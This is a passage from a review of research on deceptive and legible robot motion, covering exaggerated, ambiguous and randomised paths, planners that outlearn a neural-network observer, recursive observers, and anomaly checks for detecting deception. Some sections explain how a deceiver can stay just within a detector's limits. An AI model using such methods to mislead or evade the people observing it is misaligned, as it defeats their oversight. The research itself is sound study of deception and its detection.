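- switching: maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to t) dt, where σ(t) is the goal that the robot should suggest at time t
- ambiguous: minimise ∫ |P(true goal | path up to t) − P(decoy | path up to t)| dt.

For the switching path, σ is the decoy in the first and third quarters of the trip and the true goal in the other two. According to the model, exaggeration should deceive best because it keeps the true goal's probability low for nearly the whole trip. The ambiguous path holds that probability near one half, and the switching path reveals the goal part of the time.

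As predicted, exaggeration misled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and each strategy differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.0001). The researchers recruited 360 people online and analysed responses from 313. Each person saw one strategy, cut off at one of six points, then named a goal and rated their confidence.

The model was less accurate about how often each strategy would work. Exaggeration and ambiguity misled more people than it predicted, and switching misled fewer. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were sure that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was travelling straight up the middle. Some viewers of the switching path went by the dot's latest movement and others by the side on which it had spent more time, so two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same clip.

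### Whether the robot meant it

What people learn from a deception depends on whether they notice it. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they guessed which of two bottles a robot was about to grab and tried to snatch it first. The robot reached normally in two practice rounds, once for each bottle, and then reached deceptively.

Seven of the twelve people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two believed a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three blamed the mechanics of the arm, with one saying it "had to stretch". Someone who accepts the mechanical explanation has little reason to expect another trick, so a planner that assumes every observer learns from a deception would be wrong about some of them.

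After the deceptive round, people rated the robot as a better adversary (p < 0.001) and as less trustworthy (p < 0.01). They also found it more engaging, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The changes looked larger among the seven who saw the deception as intentional, but the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence. Several people said that the robot had followed the rules but that they now knew it could trick them. Nobody played a third honest round for comparison, so some of the change may have come from playing longer or from losing.

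*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. In it, 91 people took part in handovers with a robot that imitated the teasing of Turkish ice cream sellers. The tricks made participants enjoy the handover more but trust the robot less.

### Six rounds against the same robot

For the repeated game, Dragan and colleagues recruited 60 people and analysed data from 51. Each person saw one strategy in six different scenes with two goals each. They watched the dot for half its trip, guessed the goal, and then saw where it went. One group always saw exaggeration, another always saw ambiguity, and a third saw a mixture of deceptive and legible paths.

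In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, ambiguity fooled significantly more people than exaggeration did (p < 0.01). The printed degrees of freedom for this comparison (1 and 39) are slightly too high for two groups of at most 20 people, but the averages also clearly show that exaggeration became less effective. Over all six rounds, ambiguity fooled people about half the time and exaggeration somewhat less. Since exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, it must have averaged about 40 per cent or lower over the other five.

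The difference between the two strategies over all six rounds was not significant. Dragan and colleagues attributed this to the small number of people and rounds. A later deficit would also tend to offset a large early lead.

A simple tally shows how exaggeration can eventually work against the robot. Suppose a person starts out as if they had seen three honest trips and one deceptive one, and so expects a lie with probability 0.25. Each exaggerated path adds one to the count of lies, which raises that probability to 0.40 in the second round, 0.50 in the third, 0.57 in the fourth and 0.67 by the sixth. When the robot clearly heads for B in the sixth round, this person therefore gives A a probability of 0.67. With only two goals, a person who knows that the robot always points to the wrong one can identify the right one.

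More goals weaken this effect. If there are five, an observer who knows that the robot always lies can rule out only the goal it points to, which leaves the other four with a probability of 0.25 each. The robot loses this protection if it uses the same decoy every time it heads for a particular goal, because the observer can then infer the goal from the decoy.

### Half truth, half lie

Dragan and colleagues derived the mixture for the third group from a zero-sum game. In each round, the robot either tells the truth with a legible path or lies with an exaggerated one. The person either trusts the path or assumes the robot is going to the other goal. The table gives the person's score, and the robot's score is the negative of that number.

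| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts the path | +1 | −1 |
| Person distrusts the path | −1 | +1 |

Let q be the probability that the robot lies. A person who trusts the path scores (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, and one who distrusts it scores 2q − 1. Trusting is therefore better when q is below one half, and distrusting is better when q is above it. The two choices score equally only when q is exactly one half, and the person is then right half the time whatever they do. A robot facing a person who may learn its habits therefore gets its best guaranteed result by lying at random in half of the rounds.

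The same reasoning extends to five equally likely goals. The robot should point to each goal one time in five, whichever goal it is really heading for, so it lies in four rounds out of five. Its early movement then carries no information about the true goal. An observer's probabilities for the five goals must add up to 1, so the true goal gets 0.2 on average, no matter how the observer reasons or how much they have learned. As with an ambiguous plan, the mixture does not correct unequal priors.

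In the experiment, the robot lied in the first round, when nobody expected it, and used the mixture afterwards. This group gave significantly more wrong answers than the exaggeration group (p < 0.0001) and the ambiguity group (p < 0.001).

Part of that success was luck. On average the plan should mislead a person in 3.5 of the 6 rounds, or 58 per cent, if they can't predict it. The robot happened to lie in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and tell the truth in 3 and 5. A person who always trusted the path would have been wrong in four rounds, and one who stopped trusting it after the first lie would have been wrong in three. People in this group mostly went on trusting it, perhaps because the legible rounds restored their confidence. Dragan and colleagues expect the mixture to do no better than ambiguity over many more rounds.

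Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested a similar mixture of true and false warnings over 100 rounds. Participants played employees trying to steal data from six computers, two of which were monitored in each round. After a participant chose a computer, the program might warn that it was monitored, and the participant then attacked or withdrew. The warning always appeared when the computer was monitored, and it appeared on unmonitored computers just often enough that attacking after a warning would gain nothing on average. For a computer with a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 36 per cent chance of being monitored, the program gave a false warning in 56 per cent of the unmonitored cases, so half of the warnings for that computer were false.

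The warnings reduced attacks compared with giving none, but by less than the theory predicts for a perfectly rational attacker. The prediction assumes that a rational attacker who sees a warning will withdraw, even though attacking and withdrawing both yield zero gain on average. A person who enjoys risk, or who remembers a few lucky attacks, may still attack. Cranford and colleagues accurately reproduced people's decisions with a model that estimates the value of each option from the remembered outcomes of similar choices.

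### Twenty rounds with a slider

In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) criticised the six-round study for showing each person a fixed list of paths and for asking for a single guess at the midpoint, which a coin toss would get right half the time. They had 60 students watch a simulated robot make 20 trips to one of two targets. During each trip, the students moved a slider towards the target they thought the robot would reach.

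The robot could take an exaggerating, switching, ambiguous or straight route. It could also finish any of the three deceptive routes with an extra turn to the other target. The straight route is honest, but it starts like the exaggerating one, so Ayub and colleagues expected it to mislead people who had learned to distrust that beginning.

For 30 of the students, the program chose among the four types of route with equal probability on every trip. For the other 30, after using a type of route, it moved part of that type's probability to types it had used less often. The paper's formula would instead raise the probability of the type just used from 0.25 to 0.375, so the program presumably followed the description in the text.

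The two programs did about equally well for the first four trips. After that, the adaptive one produced significantly larger errors, measured as the slider's average distance from the true target. The reported averages, which appear to be for the adaptive program, range from 0.47 to 0.57, and only the first is significantly above 0.5, the score a student would get by leaving the slider in the middle. The adaptive program seems to have kept people from learning to infer the robot's target, but after the first trip it did not make them believe in the wrong target more often than the right one.

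Ayub and colleagues attribute the result to entropy. Over 20 trips, the adaptive program used the four types of route more evenly, with an entropy of 1.98 bits compared with 1.79 for the random program and a maximum of 2. But using routes evenly doesn't make the next one hard to predict. A student who remembers the last route can guess that the adaptive program will probably avoid it, whereas the random program's last choice doesn't help predict its next. These students found the adaptive program harder to predict, although an observer who reasoned from the odds should have found it easier. They probably learned most when the same route came up twice in a row, which happened less often with the adaptive program.

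After the last trip, all the students in the adaptive group said the robot's movement was intentional. In the bottle game, which had only one deceptive round, 7 of 12 people thought so. Repetition probably makes it harder to blame the robot's mechanics. The adaptive group rated the robot's trustworthiness at 2.2 out of 7 and its entertainment value at 6.1. The researchers didn't collect these ratings from the random group, so we can't tell from them which effects came from the adaptive choice of routes.

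### The last encounter

Research on sport supports the idea that people respond to repeated deception. In basketball, a player who looks one way and passes the other slows an opponent's reaction. In *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024) showed 34 sports students photographs of 360 passes by three players. One player faked 20 per cent of the time, one 50 per cent and one 80 per cent, and the students knew these rates. The students pressed a key to show the direction of each pass.

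| How often the player faked | Reaction to honest passes | Reaction to fakes | Errors on honest passes | Errors on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 332 ms | 349 ms | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 340 ms | 338 ms | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 347 ms | 332 ms | 6.5% | 2.0% |

The fake slowed people down significantly only when it was rare. At 50 per cent it had no significant effect, as the zero-sum game predicts for a signal that is false half the time. Against the player who usually faked, people made significantly more errors on honest passes, but the difference in reaction time was not significant after correction.

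The students seem to have adapted partly by recalling the last time the same player had looked in the same direction. They were faster and more accurate when the correct key was the same as it had been then. Once Güldenpenning and colleagues accounted for this, the player's rate of faking no longer had a significant effect on reaction times, and its effect on accuracy shrank by 36 per cent. They conclude that a player would mislead an opponent most by repeating a head movement but changing the pass. These reactions took about a third of a second, so they may be a poor guide to how someone interprets a robot's route over half a minute.

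### Exploiting the way an observer learns

A planner that knows how its observer learns can do better than mixing its actions at random. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who count a player's past actions and choose the reply that would have scored best against them. The paper defines the deception bonus as the most a player can gain by planning a sequence of actions against such an opponent, compared with announcing the best fixed mixture of actions and keeping to it.

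In the zero-sum game between the robot and the person, this opponent trusts the robot as long as it has told the truth at least as often as it has lied. A robot that alternates between lies and truths, starting with a lie, wins every round. The opponent believes the first lie because the robot has told equal numbers of truths and lies, namely zero. The opponent then distrusts the robot, so the truth succeeds and makes the counts equal again. Alternating would also beat an observer who expects the robot to repeat its last move, but a person who noticed the pattern would be right every time from then on. The alternating robot wins every round if its model of the observer's learning is correct and may lose nearly all of them if the model is wrong, while the random mixture wins half in either case.

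Ahmadi and colleagues also show that choosing the best reply to the opponent's next move can be a poor plan. In one of their games, the best immediate reply earns the player 1 point every round. If the player instead accepts 0 in one round, the opponent is led into a mistake in the next round that earns the player B points. If B is 10, alternating in this way earns 50 points in ten rounds, compared with 10 for always choosing the best immediate reply.

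In games with random payoffs, the measured bonus was substantial in zero-sum games and small in games where both players could benefit. In the zero-sum games, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The observer in these games never suspects that the player is adapting to the observer's learning, so the results show what a player can gain by deceiving a naive learner.

### A network that learns from every trip

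The observer in the study by Cao and colleagues is a neural network that reads an agent's positions one by one and gives each of five goals a probability. The researchers first trained it only on shortest routes. It then faced an agent for 400 trips, called episodes, and each episode went as follows:

1. The agent travels to its goal.
2. The network receives the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and predicts the goal.
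3. The agent's program receives the probability that the network gave each goal.
4. The network receives the full route and the true goal, and adjusts itself once so that it would give that goal a higher probability on such a route.
5. If the agent is one that learns, its program adjusts how it chooses routes.

Deceptive plans made for a fixed observer work at first, because the network hasn't been trained on anything like them. But the network learns which early moves tend to lead to which goals, without a built-in assumption that agents are efficient. If the agent takes the same detour whenever it goes to a certain goal, the network soon learns to predict that goal from the detour.

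One remedy is to adjust the agent after every episode to lower the probability that the network assigned to the true goal. Cao and colleagues call this the naive approach and argue that it suffers from adaptation lag. The agent adjusts to the network that made the latest prediction, but by the next trip that network has learned from the latest route.

Suppose an agent goes to goal A by a northern road that the network has never associated with A. The network predicts the wrong goal, so the agent becomes more likely to take the northern road again. But the network has also learned that this road can lead to A, and it predicts correctly on the next trip. The agent then switches to a southern road, and the cycle repeats. The agent's one-episode lag does not necessarily grow, but it will if the network learns a route in fewer trips than the agent needs to find a new one.

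The paper's own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, works in blocks of two episodes. Within a block, the program adjusts the agent after each episode, as in the naive approach. At the end, it measures how well the adjusted agent does against the updated network. It uses the result to make a small change to the block's starting settings, and the next block starts from the changed settings. The program therefore searches for a starting point from which the agent can stay deceptive after both sides have learned, rather than for the best reply to the last prediction.

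### What 400 episodes showed

Cao and colleagues used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares with large obstacles, and repeated every experiment 100 times. They compared their method with an honest agent, the naive approach, the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues, and Lewis and Miller's version of that model. The network gave the true goal an increasing probability with all four, and by the last episode it identified their goals early in the trip. With Cao and colleagues' method, the true goal's probability stayed lowest throughout, but the routes were somewhat longer.

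They also repeated the pirate test with the agents and networks as they were after 50, 200 and 400 episodes. The pirate followed the network's predictions in 100 trials for each combination. It caught every kind of agent more often as the number of episodes rose, but the agent that used the new method had the lowest capture rate at each stage and the slowest increase. The method therefore delays the network's learning but doesn't stop it from becoming useful to the pirate.

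It is less clear why the method works. Cao and colleagues prove that the ideal adjustment contains a term for how the agent's route changes what the network will learn from it, and they say this term lets the agent anticipate the observer. But the formula they give for the method omits the term, and their program also drops second-order terms to simplify the calculation. An agent that receives only the network's predictions couldn't calculate the missing term anyway, because it depends on the network's inner workings. The advantage may instead come from varying the routes, since the new method's routes spread out over the map as the episodes went on, while the naive agent's stayed close together.

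The rising probabilities are also hard to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of how the true goal was chosen. In one, the program picked it at random before every episode, and in the other, it picked one of five pairs of start and goal at the beginning of each experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 trips, the network could have learned to predict it without using the route, and the probability would have risen even if the agent's movements revealed nothing about the goal.

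If the goal did change at random, the comparison lacks an important competitor, an agent that draws its decoys at random as in the zero-sum game. Such an agent, by pointing to each of the five goals equally often regardless of its real one, would have held the true goal's average probability at 0.2 for as long as it could keep up the pretence on each trip. It would have needed no feedback from the network. Its routes might have been too long to be practical, and obstacles might have forced it to reveal its goal before the network's prediction, but Dragan and colleagues had already found that a random mixture kept deceiving people for longer than exaggeration did.

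The assumption that helps the planner most is that its feedback includes the probability the observer gives each destination. A convoy may find out that an assassin was waiting at the wrong place, but it won't learn those probabilities. Another assumption, that the network is told the true goal, helps the observer. This is reasonable for thieves who watch a cash truck until it stops. If the agent's arrival stays hidden, the observer would have to learn from its own guesses, and a successful deception could then teach it something false.

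No people took part, and people are likely to learn at a different pace. The network started with only honest routes and made one small adjustment per trip, while the people who watched the dot began to discount exaggeration within six rounds. The new method also changes the agent gradually, and the agent's paths took shape over hundreds of episodes. In six rounds the method would have made only three small revisions to its starting point, so a person would probably have faced a nearly fixed plan.

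## Observers who reason about why the planner acts as it does

The neural network that watched 400 trips learned to see through a detour only after the agent had taken it. A recursive observer may see through a detour the first time, by asking why a robot would choose that route. The reasoning builds up in levels, each with a model of the one before it:

1. An ordinary agent takes a cheap route to its goal and ignores anyone watching.
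2. A literal observer assumes an ordinary agent and infers its goal from the route.
3. A planner that models the literal observer picks its route to influence that observer's belief.
4. A recursive observer assumes such a planner and works out which goal would have led it to pick this route.

The levels could continue with a planner that models the recursive observer, and so on. Nearly all the planners described so far assume a literal observer.

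### Left or straight

Suppose a robot can reach goal A by a left path or a straight path of equal cost. Only the straight path leads to goal B, and the goals have equal priors. If the robot goes left, any observer knows that its goal is A. If it goes straight, the excess cost is 0 for both goals, so a literal observer gives A a probability of 0.50.

A helpful robot bound for A would prefer the left path, because it gives the goal away. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, propose a rule for how often it would do so. In its simplest form, someone who wants to show a goal picks each path with a probability proportional to the belief in that goal that the path would give a literal observer. For A, that belief is 1 after "left" and 0.50 after "straight", so the robot goes left two times in three. For B, it always goes straight. A recursive observer who sees "straight"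 therefore gives A a probability of

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The straight path is now evidence against A, because a helpful robot bound for A would probably have gone left. The exact probability depends on the literal observer from which the reasoning starts. If that observer expected ordinary robots bound for A to use both paths equally often, it would give A a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.50, and the same steps would then lead to 0.20.

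The next table shows what happens when the observer's expectation is wrong. Robots bound for A behave differently in each row, which changes the correct probability of A after "straight".

| How robots bound for A travel | Correct probability of A | Literal observer | Observer who expects signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight, ignoring the observer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Left or straight equally often | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
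| Left two times in three, as a signal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always straight, to hide A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An observer who expects signalling underestimates the probability of A whenever the robot isn't signalling. A deceptive robot can exploit this by going straight, which lowers that observer's estimate to 0.25. Going straight can keep a literal observer's estimate at 0.50, but no lower. An observer who suspected the robot of hiding A would know that it always goes straight, so their estimate would stay at 0.50.

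The planner can also be wrong about the observer. If it is heading for B and assumes a literal observer, it predicts that going straight will leave the observer undecided, and it may add a second signal that a recursive observer doesn't need. If it assumes a recursive observer, it expects going straight to produce a belief in B of 0.75, but a literal observer's belief is only 0.50.

### Showing and doing

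People change their routes when they want someone to learn from them. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goals. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who didn't know where the reward was, would do after seeing their moves. Every path ended at the goal, so any route would have revealed it eventually. For two of the goals, the group showing a partner still took the more distinctive route more often, an average of 1.82 times per goal compared with 1.05 for the group just doing the task (p < 0.001). They also swerved more often on the way to the remaining goal (p = 0.03), which the model had not predicted.

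A further experiment with 58 people used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player points, which gives eight possible combinations. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing a partner which colours were safe visited a wider mix of them and revisited squares more often, 1.38 times per round compared with 0.10. A standard learning program built on the assumption that the demonstrator was only pursuing rewards also learned more from the people who were showing.

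Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found that demonstrators take risks to communicate information. Eighty people crossed grids with green tiles that were either strong, and usually carried the player over the next square, or weak, and usually didn't. People who had to show a partner whether their tiles were strong or weak jumped more often, and more of these jumps risked landing on a penalty square. A risky jump is a good signal that the tiles are strong only if the partner reasons that nobody would take the risk with weak ones. A simulated demonstrator that modeled its partner as only counting successful jumps did not take the extra risks.

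### Which assumption is safer

If some people signal their objective through their actions and others don't, a robot that learns by watching them has to decide which to assume. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this choice as a common-payoff game, in which the person and the robot receive the same score. The person knows an objective, such as which places are safe to walk on, and the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. The score can measure how accurate the robot's inference is or how well the robot then performs.

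A literal person simply pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes that the person does so. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic person. Milli and Dragan proved that in any such game the four pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
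3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof assumes that the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The first assumption implies that no robot does better with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic robot, or with a literal person than the literal robot. Combining these two comparisons with the second assumption gives the ranking.

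A robot that mistakenly takes a signalling person literally does at least as well as one that looks for signals from a person who isn't sending any. Milli and Dragan therefore consider the literal assumption safer.

Their illustration has the same structure as the left-or-straight example. A robot knows it may walk on the pavement, and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. The table gives numbers for this example, assuming grass is allowed half the time. The error is the squared difference between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not), averaged over all cases.

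| Person | Robot | Robot's probability that grass is allowed, after seeing the person on the pavement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 0.25 |

A robot that interprets a pedagogic person's actions literally remains unsure when it could have been certain. If it instead assumes that a literal person is teaching, it is sometimes certain but wrong.

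### A better model that inferred worse

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations with coloured tiles. After each demonstration, the robot guessed which of the eight combinations was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one with people who were showing the task. When simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, so it failed to do better with real people because they differ from the model.

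One possible explanation was that some of the people asked to show had acted literally. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more. Giving that robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour did not help either, although this model predicted the demonstrations far better.

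Milli and Dragan give a small example of how a model can predict actions better but infer goals worse. Suppose people bound for A make either a move that only they make or a shared move, and people bound for B make either a different move of their own or the shared one. In nine trips, the shared move occurs in one of the three to A and two of the six to B. The more predictive model gives the shared move its true frequency of one third for each goal. With equal priors, this model leaves the robot undecided whenever it sees the shared move. A less accurate model, which puts the frequency at two thirds for B, gives B a probability of 0.67, and B was the right answer two times out of three. (The paper misprints an exponent in a way that would reverse the result, but the nine trips do support it.)

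In this example, the equal priors cause the problem. Two thirds of the trips went to B, and with priors that reflected this, the more predictive model would also have inferred the goals better. In general, though, better prediction does not guarantee better goal inference, because a model can also improve its predictions of movements unrelated to the goal.

### When the robot acts and the person interprets

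Legible planning reverses these roles. The theorem still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on which player is human, but each player must now meet the assumption previously made about the other. With a literal observer, the robot's route has to work at least as well as an ordinary route, which a good planner can usually manage. The person has to respond optimally to the kind of robot they expect, which is doubtful given how often people in the earlier studies overlooked short cuts or favoured nearby goals.

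The advice to designers also changes. In Milli and Dragan's setting, the designer chooses how the robot interprets a person's behaviour, and the literal robot is safer. When the designer instead chooses how the robot acts, as in legible planning, the same ranking implies that signalling is safer, because a robot that signals to a literal observer does at least as well as an ordinary robot whether the person turns out to be literal or recursive. A planner that assumes a literal observer also does at least as well as it predicted if the observer is in fact recursive and expects exactly this kind of signalling.

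The ranking doesn't cover a planner that designs its signals for a recursive observer but meets a literal one, like the robot that expects the observer's belief in B to be 0.75 when it is actually 0.50. The theorem also compares averages over all the goals, so a single trip can go worse. It doesn't cover deception, where the planner and observer want different things.

Evidence on how people interpret demonstrations is mixed. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the routes over the coloured tiles and asked which colours were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching a demonstrator who really had been trying to communicate multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while being told so multiplied them by only 1.14 (p < 0.05). There was no sign that this instruction lowered accuracy when the demonstrator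 had only been doing the task. In the experiment with green tiles, the instruction had no detectable effect on the 320 observers (p = 0.90).

The effect seems to be larger in young children. Ho and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either said "Look, watch this" first or said nothing. Four-year-olds then received blocks that weren't magnetic, and those who had heard the remark tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. A recursive observer model explains this well. In the model, the child takes the action as deliberate evidence and so draws a stronger conclusion from it.

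In all these studies the demonstrator was a person, and the intention to communicate was either announced or easy to suspect. When a robot arm swings to the left, observers aren't told that the movement is a signal. The people who attributed the arm's odd movements to its joints were not reasoning about signals at all, so we can't assume that a planner's observer will reason recursively.

### Opponents who think further ahead

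When the two sides have opposing interests, the deeper reasoner can exploit the shallower one. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this with a buyer who walks to either an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller knows how far away each fruit is, infers from the walk which one the buyer likes, and sets prices for a later sale. Walking a long way for an apple suggests a strong liking for apples. A literal observer makes the same kind of inference from the cost of a route.

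A buyer who models this seller sometimes has reason to walk to the fruit they like less, so that the seller lowers the price of the one they prefer. A seller who models that buyer then learns to reinterpret the choice or ignore it. The simulated buyers and sellers aimed only to maximize their own earnings, so neither the deception nor the scepticism had to be programmed in.

A seller can also be too sceptical. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) describes simulated agents that expected their partner to be more devious than it was. They mistook honest behaviour for trickery and lost money as a result.

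A shallow reasoner can't protect itself by considering deeper opponents, because each level models only the levels below it. A literal observer, for example, considers only ordinary agents with different goals. To consider a planner that models the literal observer, it would have to model its own reasoning within one of its hypotheses, and it would then no longer be a literal observer. The observer also can't tell from Bayes' rule alone that a hypothesis is missing.

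### Noticing that nothing fits

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, give the shallower agent a way to notice that its opponent matches none of its hypotheses, without having to understand what the opponent is doing. The agent works as follows:

1. For each kind of opponent it knows, it simulates many sequences of actions and the rewards it would have received.
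2. It rules out a kind of opponent if the real actions are unlike the simulated ones, or if its own total reward is outside the range it would expect.
3. Once it has ruled out a kind of opponent, it never considers that kind again.
4. When no kind is left, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive strategy.

They tested this in a game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of senders who make random offers and senders who bargain. Refusing low offers can push a bargaining sender to offer more, but it has no effect on a random one, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from a random sender.

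A sender who models this receiver pretends to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would almost never make, and then offers much less. The receiver keeps believing the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, including a run of low ones. The deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on how greedy it was.

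The check can detect deception that Bayes' rule misses. The receiver tests whether offers look random by compressing the record of them with gzip, a common file-compression program. A record with many repeated offers shrinks more than a random one would. To avoid detection, the sender has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total near what a random sender would give. If the receiver detects deception, it refuses every later offer. Refusing lowers the receiver's earnings too, but the threat changes how the sender plays. At one setting, the check reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

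The check also caused false alarms. At strict settings, the receiver often decided that a truly random sender wasn't random and refused all its offers. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings from a mildly greedy sender by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender. The deceptive sender could also simulate the check and stay just within what it allowed, so the check limited the deception but didn't end it.

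The same mechanism protected a deceiver in a zero-sum game. A player who knew which of two payoff tables applied acted as if the other one did. A literal opponent believed the bluff, but an opponent that reasoned more deeply recognized and exploited it. With the mechanism, the bluffer noticed that its opponent wasn't behaving like a literal observer and switched to the move with the best worst-case payoff. In this game that was the honest move, and both sides then scored 0.

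The check's reward comparison is harder to apply to a guard watching a robot, because the guard may receive no reward until the robot arrives. Its behaviour comparison is easier to apply. If a robot walks to one office and then turns back for another, its path is not an efficient route to any single destination, and a guard could notice this and stop the robot without knowing its goal. But a robot that turned back for a forgotten key would also look inefficient. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that innocent mistakes and wrong assumptions can set off the alarm, and suggest replacing the yes-or-no check with a degree of confidence. They tested the mechanism only on simulated agents.

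### Equilibrium instead of levels

A planner could avoid choosing a level by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the left-or-straight example, repeating the steps leads towards one. After "straight", the observer's probability for A is 1/2 at the literal level, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, approaching 0. In the limit, a robot bound for A always goes left, and "straight" always means B. Milli and Dragan describe the same kind of repetition as a way to solve games in which one player teaches another.

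This equilibrium communicates perfectly if both sides follow it, but it also leads to the largest error when the observer's model is wrong. If something the observer can't see blocks the left path, a robot bound for A has to go straight. A literal observer would then give A a probability of 0.50, and an observer one level up would give it 0.25. An observer who relies on the equilibrium would be certain that the goal was B.

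The example also has a worse equilibrium. Suppose both sides score a point when the person names the right goal. The robot always goes straight, and the person always answers "A" after seeing it go straight. A robot bound for A already gets its point, and one bound for B has no other path. The person sees the same movement for both goals, so no other answer would do better. Neither side has a reason to change, but the person is right only half the time. The robot and the person would need some way to settle on the better equilibrium.

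Alon, Barnby and colleagues object that equilibrium requires common knowledge, meaning that both sides must know the game, know that the other knows it, and so on. Game theory can include private information, such as a robot's goal, but the players must still agree on what that information might be. A person who has just met a robot in a corridor is unlikely to know its candidate goals, let alone how it weighs them. People also seem to reason only a few levels deep about each other, and the study of buyers and sellers cites an estimated average of about 1.6 levels.

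Equilibrium is more useful in zero-sum games, because a player's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, however deeply that opponent reasons. The robot that lies at random half the time has this guarantee even if the observer can rerun its planner, as long as the random choices stay secret. The guarantee also depends on the planner modelling the game correctly. For example, a planner that thinks a false alarm lowers the guard's score by 10, when it has no effect, would compute the equilibrium for a guard who hesitates but face one who stops every robot.

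## Planners that learn the observer's model or allow for several

Researchers have tried four ways to make planners less dependent on a guess about the observer. A planner can fit its observer model to data, which requires many judgements of many movements. It can assume that people infer goals imprecisely, and choose behaviour they will still understand. It can plan for a set of possible observers, if someone can list them. Or the designer can leave the planner unchanged and teach people how the robot moves.

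### Ten scores for the same eight movements

The choice of observer model matters most when different models disagree about the same movement. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten scoring functions from six papers, including Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score and the version Nikolaidis and colleagues made for a particular viewpoint. They designed eight reaches by hand in which a real robot arm picked up one of three coloured objects. Each of 640 people watched clips showing 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of one reach and guessed the object after each clip. The researchers took the share of correct guesses as a clip's true legibility and correlated it with each function's score.

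The correlations were mostly around 0.5, but those for several functions from reinforcement learning were negative. These functions subtract points for longer paths to keep the robot efficient. A longer clip shows more of the reach, so people guess better while the score falls.

The same effect may inflate the results for the other functions. Any score that rises as the arm travels will correlate with people's accuracy, even if it is no higher for a clear reach than for a confusing one at the same stage. A fairer test would compare the eight reaches with one another at each cut-off, but eight is too few for a precise answer.

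Dragan and Srinivasa's score did about as well as the others on these clips, but it correlated only weakly or moderately with the other functions. Two planners could therefore have equally good observer models by this measure and still choose different paths. The best function that didn't need people's guesses as input uses the angle between the hand's movement and the direction of the goal. Many viewers in the restaurant study also said they judged by direction.

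In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score was higher for the straighter reach, but people found the other one easier to read, so the correlation was negative. With only two reaches, one wrong ranking was enough to reverse the sign. Wallkotter and colleagues also left every function at its published settings, and some might have done better after tuning.

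### Fitting the model to people's guesses

The same three researchers proposed learning the scoring function instead of writing it by hand. The method of Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, works as follows:

1. Mark 100 evenly spaced points along a path.
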